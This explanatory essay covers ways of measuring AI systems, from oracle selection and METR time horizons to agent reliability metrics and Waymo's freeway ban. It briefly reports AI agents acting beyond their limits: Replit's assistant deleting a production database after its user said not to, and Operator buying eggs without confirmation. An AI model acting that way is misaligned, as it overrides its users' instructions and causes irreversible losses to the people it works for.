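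Researchers' expectations can influence their choice of task in either direction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that its writers are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself, and that this could affect how they do the research. They recruited collaborators with different views and want to add "adversarial collaborators" to the core team in future.

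Human help also raises the question of whose success it was. Kapoor and colleagues address this by recording every intervention and the reason for it, so that readers can decide for themselves. They say that blaming the scaffold for its crash, rather than the agent, was a judgement call. With such a record, they can claim that an agent published an app with a person on call to help. That claim is enough to worry Apple, since a spammer can approve a security prompt as easily as a researcher can. The record doesn't show that the agent could have done everything alone.

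Help given before a run starts is easier to overlook. People could stop Lin's agents during the run but not steer them, though Lin had designed the system that divided up their work. Carlini reports putting most of the effort into the tests and feedback that kept the agents on course. It is harder to tell whether such work brings out an ability or supplies part of it than to tell who approved the security prompt.

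### Recognising the good attempt

A best-of-many result is useful only if someone can tell which attempt was the good one. Researchers often sidestep this problem with oracle selection. They collect many answers to a question, compare them with the answer key, and credit the system if any answer is right. The "oracle" is an imaginary judge that always picks a correct answer when there is one. pass@k works the same way, though people seldom call it oracle selection.

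In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks greatly understate what AI can do. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, then compared the best single model on each benchmark with oracles, which are idealized ways of choosing among the models. One oracle assigned each question to the model with the best chance of answering it correctly. A more powerful one picked a correct answer from the finished answers of all 21 models, if there was one.

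| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | 82.4% | $0.17 |
| Oracle picks from one attempt by each model | 91.7% | $0.93 |
| Oracle picks from ten attempts by each model | 95.2% | $9.34 |

The oracle that chose a model in advance reached 88.8%. Fowler and colleagues corrected this figure for lucky streaks.

According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is the average percentage reduction in errors on each benchmark when the oracle has ten attempts from every model, or 210 answers per question. Several benchmarks were already nearly solved, so removing a handful of errors counted as a very large reduction. Across all 16, the average error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of about 73%. The average cost per question rose about 55-fold, but Fowler and colleagues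 expect a smarter procedure, such as stopping at the first correct answer, to be much cheaper.

The paper acknowledges that its judge, an oracle, is perfect and free, and that real judges are neither. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 94%, while the oracle scored 100% with just one attempt from each model. But GPQA questions have four options. If 21 people guessed at random, at least one of them would be right 99.8% of the time, so an oracle could get a nearly perfect score from guesses alone, without the models.

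Even a fairly good checker can approve more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a system solves a hard problem on 1% of attempts, and a checker approves every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will approve on average one right answer and about five wrong ones, so an approved answer has only about a one in six chance of being correct. The proof checker Lean avoids this problem because it doesn't accept false proofs in ordinary use, so a single correct proof can be picked out from thousands of attempts.

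Most work has no checker as reliable as Lean. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, Carlini had them compile most of its files with GCC and only the rest with their own compiler to help locate the faults, which was possible because a good C compiler already existed. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) notes that, for the browser, another agent judged at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. That check was only as reliable as the agent. Apple's reviewers approved an app with a switch that didn't work and a false phone number. To check the research papers, Kirgis and colleagues needed people who had spent months on the same questions.

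The same limit applies to the determined user. Someone testing code to break into a computer system quickly finds out whether it works, so they can discard 999 failures. But a novice with 100 sets of instructions for making a dangerous chemical may have no way to tell which one is correct.

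## The case for judging by typical results

Most people who use an AI system type a request in their own words, leave the settings unchanged, and use the first answer. Few run it 20 times and keep the best result. The system's value to most users therefore depends on its average result on the tasks they bring.

Suppose a travel company gives an agent 1,000 booking changes a week. Each success saves $6 of staff time, and each failure costs $4 to fix. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the company gains 1,000 × (0.8 × $6 − 0.2 × $4), or $4,000 a week. At 40% it breaks even. Raising pass@1 from 80% to 85% is worth another $500 a week. Because the company makes only one attempt per customer, a higher pass@20 by itself is worth nothing.

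The company could pay an expert to find better prompts. Its typical result would then be the one it gets with those prompts, and the expert's fee would count as a cost. "Typical" here means typical for a particular user, so an average is useful only to people whose tasks and conditions resemble those the average was measured on.

### Which tasks and which users

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

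A researcher who gives agents nine training-run checks for every inference task will see them succeed about 74% of the time, while one who gives the same agents equal numbers of each will see them succeed 52% of the time. Both researchers could accurately describe their result as typical of their experience.

Udinmwen also reports that some top researchers run up coding-agent bills of $23,000 a day. Someone on a free plan may get a smaller model, a lower reasoning budget or a limit on how long the agent can work, so a result from the most expensive tier is typical only for the people who pay for it.

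### New questions of the same kind

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's own questions, but users ask different ones. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from the accuracy it would have on the wider population of similar questions (generalised accuracy).

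An evaluator may estimate a model's accuracy at 80% both on a benchmark and on the wider set of questions it represents, but the second estimate is less certain. Running the model many more times on the same questions can establish its benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but it can't remove the risk that the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy questions.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how large this difference is. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, and did this with two different prompts. If there are N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is

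(σ² + w/R) / N,

where σ² is the variance in success probability from one problem to another, and w is the average randomness within a problem, p(1 − p). More runs shrink only w/R. More problems shrink everything.

Results in this test varied little between runs. On average, about 80% of the problems came out the same way in all five, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Treating all 495 runs as independent would make the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed benchmark. With the correct intervals for new problems, the data couldn't distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard.

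NIST proposes estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard statistical tool that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, estimates the distribution's spread from the test results, and averages the AI model's chance of success over the distribution.

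That average can differ from the chance of success on an average question. If a model's log-odds on a question of average difficulty are 1, it has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. But if the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalised accuracy is only about 65%, because hard questions lower its chances by more than easy ones raise them.

NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. The estimates were similar to plain averages and had narrower confidence intervals, but the method required more assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In those cases, a buyer could be confident that one model had done better on the benchmark's questions, but not that it would do better on similar new ones.

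The method can also distinguish two kinds of variation behind similar averages: variation between questions and variation across repeated attempts at the same question. A set of models scored roughly 83% on two groups of reasoning tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. The table results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. A user who keeps asking the same kind of table question will therefore tend to get stable results, good or bad, while a user checking arguments will see more mixed results on a single question.

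Neither technique guarantees that the questions resemble a particular user's work. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public LeetCode problems and acknowledge that treating these as a random sample from a larger population is an idealisation. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient notes would learn more from testing models on 200 of its own notes than from a very precise estimate of generalised accuracy on programming puzzles.

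### The same question in different words

Users phrase the same question differently. Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly across wordings with the same meaning. They estimate it as the share of tested wordings the model answers correctly, so a model that succeeds on seven of ten wordings has an estimated accessibility of 70%. The average accessibility across all the questions is the chance that the model correctly answers a random question in a random wording. This is closer to a user's typical result than ordinary benchmark accuracy is.

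The researchers got the wordings by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite benchmark questions with different sentence structures and tones. They dropped rewrites that were nearly identical to the originals and kept those that other models judged to have the same meaning. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic process on 97% to 98%. Every question in the final set had at least five wordings. The study covered six benchmarks and more than twenty models, most of them small or old by the standards of late 2026.

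For the median model, the outcome depended on the wording for 55% of the questions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The figure was 37% on MMLU and 20% to 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and one software tool-use benchmark. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, mainly because the models got most of those wrong however they were worded.

An ordinary benchmark uses only one wording of each question, which sometimes misrepresents how a model usually does on that question. For the median model, the result on the benchmark's wording contradicted the result on most wordings for 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. Any of these questions would be a misleading example of what the model usually gets right or wrong.

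These errors went in both directions, so they affected the averages much less. Ordinary accuracy and average accessibility ranked the models in almost the same order. One wording per question therefore seems good enough for a rough ranking, but not for judging a model on any single question.

Rewording a prompt also reveals more inconsistency than repeating it. Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of cases when it answered the same TruthfulQA wording twice, and in 17.2% when it answered two different wordings. Faghih and colleagues compared five wordings with five repeats of one wording in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In 11 of them, varying the wording significantly raised the chance of at least one success and lowered the chance of all five attempts succeeding. An evaluator who only repeats a prompt will tend to overestimate how consistently the model works for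 people who phrase things their own way.

Averages are least helpful when two models are nearly tied, since one can lead on getting all five wordings right while the other leads on getting at least one right. Most of these reversals among the study's closely matched pairs were small, though. Both differences exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and the data were strong enough to confirm both in eight of those. In one large reversal, on the tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini and the tiny Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal averages, but GPT-5.4-Mini led by 9.6 points on getting all five right and trailed by 6.8 points on getting at least one right.

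Changing a default setting can have a similar hidden effect. When the researchers switched on the "thinking" mode of six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3 points. But 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% became less accessible, and the share that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. If a company made that switch for all its users, many would notice a change on their own questions, even though the average score barely moved.

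A language model wrote the study's wordings, and each counted equally, although some real phrasings are far more common than others. Real users also make typing errors and leave out information, and many don't write in English, the only language tested. Still, testing two wordings of half the questions takes no more answers than a normal benchmark run, and it estimated average accessibility about as precisely as accuracy on every benchmark except the smallest.

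### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon is meant to show how difficult a task a user can hand to a model, which an average success rate doesn't show. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes.

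METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

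METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted on the forum LessWrong. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. GPT-5's two figures imply a factor of about 1.8, which is enough to calculate its horizon at any other success rate.

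| Success level | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 30 seconds | implied by the curve |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's figure |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's figure |
| 20% | about 12.5 hours | implied by the curve |

All four rows describe the same model in the same test. A user who can easily spot a failure and start again might care about the 20% row, while one who can't check the work might want a 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

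The choice of level can also change which model looks better. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the lead at 20 minutes, ahead of Grok 4.

The 80% figure isn't a fully separate measurement, however. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that its curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately because it has only two parameters. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks.

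Even among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with one recurring two-hour task may therefore find that the model nearly always does it or never does.

More recent horizons are longer and much less certain. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, METR was also describing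 AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Part of the uncertainty comes from the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than the horizon of any particular model.

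The assumption about doubling may also be wrong for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in the 2-to-30-minute range, where difficulty changes little, so a small change in success rate could change the horizon a lot.

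### Test tasks and real work

METR's horizons measure average attempts under favourable conditions. Before the main test, METR uses separate practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold for each model and fixes spurious failures. It also checks that the model had enough computation. This makes the results closer to what the psychologists call maximum performance than to typical performance. The tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and markable by computer, whereas much real work depends on earlier conversations and other people's preferences. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is marked automatically.

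*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this gap is enormous. Naam used leading models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, to estimate that METR's 80% horizon would have been 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Using company data, Naam found that this was 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google. Those ratios put the real-work horizons at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

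The larger number in this comparison is extrapolated well beyond 16 hours, where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Matching the estimates to the models the companies had used brought the ratios down to 33 and 41. These gaps are still large and fit METR's own findings about messy work. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If no one can do one real task in ten, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even a few impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon considerably.

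The time horizon also depends on the success level chosen. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps a couple of hours on that kind of work. Naam's ratio implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Enthusiasts and sceptics could therefore cite very different figures, both describing ordinary results inside the same company.

### Guessing as a habit

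Typical results depend on what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. For example, a model that doesn't know a fact can say so or make something up. An evaluator can measure this tendency by taking the questions the model didn't answer correctly and counting how many it answered wrongly instead of declining.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 24 wrong answers and the second gives two, and both respond "I don't know" to the rest. Their accuracy is identical, but when the first model gives an answer it is right 71% of the time, compared with 97% for the second. A user who can't check the answers would find the second far more useful.

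Many benchmarks hide this difference because they give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score. But wrong answers often harm users. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, guessing helps users on average only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Some of this guessing may reflect a lack of ability, since a model may be unable to detect which of its answers are unreliable. Telling the model to answer only when it is confident can test this. If the wrong answers mostly disappear and the right ones stay, the model could already tell them apart and was guessing by default. A skilled user could then add the instruction, but the many people who never think to would still get the guesses.

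### What an average leaves out

An average measured in dollars counts the rare disasters and rare feats that critics say averages hide. Suppose an agent saves a company $4 on nearly every job but destroys a database worth $1 million on one job in 10,000. Its success rate of 99.99% looks excellent, but the disasters cost an average of $100 per job, so the company loses an average of about $96 per job. A discovery worth $1 million on one job in 10,000 would likewise add an average of $100 per job.

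The objection applies to average success rates, which treat all successes as equal and all failures as equal, but not to average benefit, which weights each result by its value. Over many jobs, the total benefit is close to the number of jobs times the average benefit per job, even if a few jobs produce most of it. That average is still the right number for deciding whether a system will pay for itself.

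The average is hard to measure, though. A test of 500 jobs has a 95% chance of missing an event that happens once in 10,000 jobs, so the evaluator has to estimate rare events separately and add them in. If losing one database would bankrupt a company, the company can't rely on even an exact average, because it may not survive long enough to collect the gains.

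## The case for judging by failures

When a company lets an agent work on its customer database unsupervised, nobody is there to catch a mistake before it takes effect. The agent's usefulness then depends on how rare, foreseeable and mild its failures are. Safety engineers have long reasoned this way about aircraft and nuclear reactors, where one failure can kill people.

Aviation regulators certify aircraft based on their possible failures rather than their average performance. They sort these failures into classes from minor to catastrophic, and the worse the class, the rarer its failures have to be. The US target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which applies the thinking behind such standards to AI agents.

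Engineers can't show that an aircraft meets this target through test flights alone. For 95% confidence, they would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of nonstop flying by a single aircraft. So they also study the design, work out how each part could fail, and estimate how likely each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody has yet drawn up a comparable catalogue of possible failures for AI agents, so evaluators have to rely much more on tests.

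How much reliability matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestions and lose only a little time. If an unsupervised agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day with a 90% success rate, about 100 customers get the wrong result. Failure is more likely on long jobs, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time.

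Some failures also do far more harm than others. OpenAI's Operator agent bought a user a dozen eggs for $31 without asking for confirmation. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after its user had told it not to.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents. People disagree about what counts as a failure, such as when an agent gets the right result by breaking a rule. Agents also face an open-ended range of requests, and the websites and software they use keep changing. The researchers therefore measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour that safety standards in several industries share.

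| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Variation in results, actions and costs across runs |
| Robustness | Whether it still works when conditions change | Accuracy under changed conditions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail | Stated confidence compared with actual results |
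| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks with a violation, and the severity of the violations |

The most important measure of consistency is outcome consistency. If an agent's observed success rate on a task is p, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and its overall score is the average over all the tasks. Suppose an airline's agent gets the same refund request five times and approves it three times. Its success rate is 0.6 if approval is correct, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. It would score 1 if it approved the request every time, and also if it refused every time.

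An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to separate consistency from ability. Model A from the first section, which always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, scores 1. Model B, which has a 70% chance on every task, scores only 0.16. The score is 1 minus twice the gap between the chance of solving a task at least once in two attempts and the chance of solving it both times. For B those chances are 91% and 49%, and 1 − 2 × (0.91 − 0.49) is 0.16.

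Five runs make inconsistent agents look slightly better than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task should score 0, but it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so its average score over many such tasks will be 0.2. The bias matters less for comparisons between models, since every model gets five runs.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An AI code reviewer that reports 70% confidence in every finding, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a programmer decide which findings to check.

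The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score but leave safety out. To score safety, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from one. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so an agent that causes a disaster on 1% of tasks would score 0.99. Averaging that with the other scores would make a dangerous agent look excellent, so the researchers report safety separately and treat any decline in it as violating a hard constraint.

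Even on its own, the safety score can hide disastrous violations. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, though most companies would much prefer it to the first agent. Companies therefore need to see the frequency and severity of violations separately, and Rabanser and colleagues report both.

### Small gains over two years

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The researchers also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

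Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, and they changed details such as date formats and data field names. In another test, they gave the agents' tools a 20% chance of failing, for example by timing out. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

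Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks allow more kinds of failure.

Some parts of reliability improved much more than others. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their outcome consistency stayed low. They still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount, the most common violation on τ-bench. On GAIA, models got better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but not at predicting which tasks they would fail, so a company can't use their confidence to decide which results a person should check.

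Most agents coped well when a tool failed or the data changed format, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions, much like the models in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

The overall score probably understates the progress. Most models already scored close to the maximum for handling tool failures and format changes, so two thirds of the robustness score had little room to rise. The consistency score also penalises an agent for reaching the right result by different routes. Such variation is a problem for an auditor but may not bother a customer, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want to leave this penalty out.

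The tests also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and the airline sample was small, at 26 tasks. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The results are good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy over those two years, but they don't show that it must keep lagging.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

An obvious objection is that models will become reliable as they improve, so separate tests of reliability are a waste of effort. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence without being overconfident.

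Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, but they call the argument "practically vacuous" because current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks. Two models with the same accuracy can fail as differently as Models A and B. Model A's developer can study the tasks the model always fails, and its user can give those tasks to someone else, but neither remedy works for Model B.

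The formula for outcome consistency shows how accurate a model must be before the objection holds. At 60% average accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so accuracy barely constrains it. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so accuracy guarantees high consistency only when few failures are left.

Part of the predictability score also rises with accuracy. It uses the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent that states its true average success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, even though it cannot tell in either case which tasks it will fail. The small overall gain in reliability is more striking because some of the reliability score improves automatically as models get more accurate.

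The researchers also expect the objection to stay irrelevant because evaluators keep making benchmarks harder. This argument is more convincing for benchmarks than for jobs. An airline's refund policy needn't get harder every year, so an agent that processes refunds could approach perfect accuracy and become reliable as it does. But companies tend to give better agents longer and riskier work, at which the agents will again be far from perfect.

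A system with 99% accuracy still fails ten times in every 1,000 jobs, and its accuracy doesn't limit how bad those failures can be. Regulators would never license an aircraft that failed catastrophically on 1% of flights. High-stakes work would need separate safety tests at least until greater capability made the worst failures extremely rare.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their results vary more. But their measure scores a model that always fails as perfectly consistent, so it can't show whether stronger models are more likely to be right every time. Humanity's First Exam, the Google benchmark of easy questions, does measure this.

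### The floor on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families. Each family has four closely related versions of one task, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting rule. The main score, family pass^4, gives credit for consistent success across repeated runs and across the four versions.

The top five models' scores, which average 85.8% as mentioned earlier, range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of the gap between this average and their 96% to 98% on a single try follows from arithmetic. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each of four answers right, it gets all four right only about 89% of the time. The lower score mainly shows how a 3% error rate adds up for someone who needs every answer to be correct.

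Stronger models did have much higher floors. Among the models that Kelly and colleagues highlight, family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, while the score for succeeding at least once was never below 98.5%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The highlighted models would all look almost equally good at elementary tasks if judged only by whether they succeed at least once. A company that judged them that way could choose one of the weakest, which seldom gets a whole family right.

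On these questions, then, reliability rises with capability if reliability means being right every time. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' results because their score deliberately gives no credit for being right. A weak model can be consistent because it always fails, and it can become less consistent as it improves, when it starts to sometimes solve tasks it never used to solve.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols. The 73% depends partly on how many picture questions the benchmark contains, but the weakness still matters to someone who needs a model to count items in photographs. They should expect more trouble than the model's mathematics scores suggest, and paying for more reasoning may not help much.

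These scores don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because of how the researchers chose the questions. They started from widely shared social media posts about elementary AI mistakes and identified the skills involved. They then wrote new seed prompts for each skill and tried each one four times on five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI). They kept only the prompts that drew at least one wrong answer.

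This filter strongly favours questions that models often fail. Suppose all five models have the same chance of failing a question, and each attempt is independent. A question they fail half the time will almost certainly get through the filter, since it needs only one failure in 20 attempts. One they fail 3% of the time will get through 46% of the time, and one they fail 0.1% of the time will get through only 2% of the time. The benchmark will therefore exclude most questions that models nearly always get right.

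The seeds also had to have what the researchers call "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. Some people take such failures as proof that a model doesn't understand the question, but wrong answers are a problem for people who depend on them whether or not the model understands. For these users, the benchmark is good evidence that leading models still make mistakes on simple tasks and a fair guide to where they make them. To estimate how often they will encounter such mistakes, they would need a random sample of their own easy questions.

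The selection also makes comparisons between models a little unfair. The researchers chose questions partly because the five models they used as a filter had failed them, which puts those five at a disadvantage.

### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to decide how much a few failures should count against a very good average. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and on 11 November the DMV stopped allowing them on the state's freeways.

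Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). On Highway 280, a driverless car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo complied with California's order to halt freeway rides and paused them in the rest of the country too. It said there had been no collisions or injuries (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

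Waymo's safety record looks excellent. According to the company's figures, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found an advantage for Waymo, though a smaller one. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin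 it was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

The IIHS counted crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police, including those without injuries, so its numbers needn't match Waymo's. Together, the two sets of figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the city streets where Waymo has driven most.

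These data provide very little evidence about freeway construction zones. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways. Its comparison also counts only crashes, so a car that drives through a group of road workers without hitting anyone adds to the safe miles. The IIHS data end before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public. Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough", which it decides through a separate safety review before releasing new software.

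The absence of injuries on the freeway isn't very reassuring either. Suppose one in ten incidents like those in November would injure someone. There would still be about a two in three chance that four such incidents injured no one. This is why safety engineers investigate near misses instead of waiting for someone to get hurt.

The DMV had only a handful of incidents to judge by, but they showed the same mistake recurring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, a filing with the federal road safety agency, lists six occasions in April 2026, five of them on the same day, when Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

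Waymo said it had paused freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones. It resumed them in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. When the cars entered another closure in the autumn, the DMV had good reason to conclude, even without a precise failure rate, that the repair hadn't fully worked.

The failures also came in clusters, with five errors in one day in Phoenix and three cars in one closure on Route 101. Human drivers tend to make their mistakes separately, but cars running the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way. One unusual arrangement of cones could therefore put many cars among road workers on the same night, even if the average crash rate is low.

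To tell whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, the DMV would also need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly and how often people drive into closed roads. If the cars are safer overall on freeways, the ban could lead to more injuries, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Anyone who judges a system by its failures has to consider this risk. A regulator that banned every system after a serious mistake would also have kept Waymo off city streets, where its record suggests it has prevented hundreds of injury crashes.

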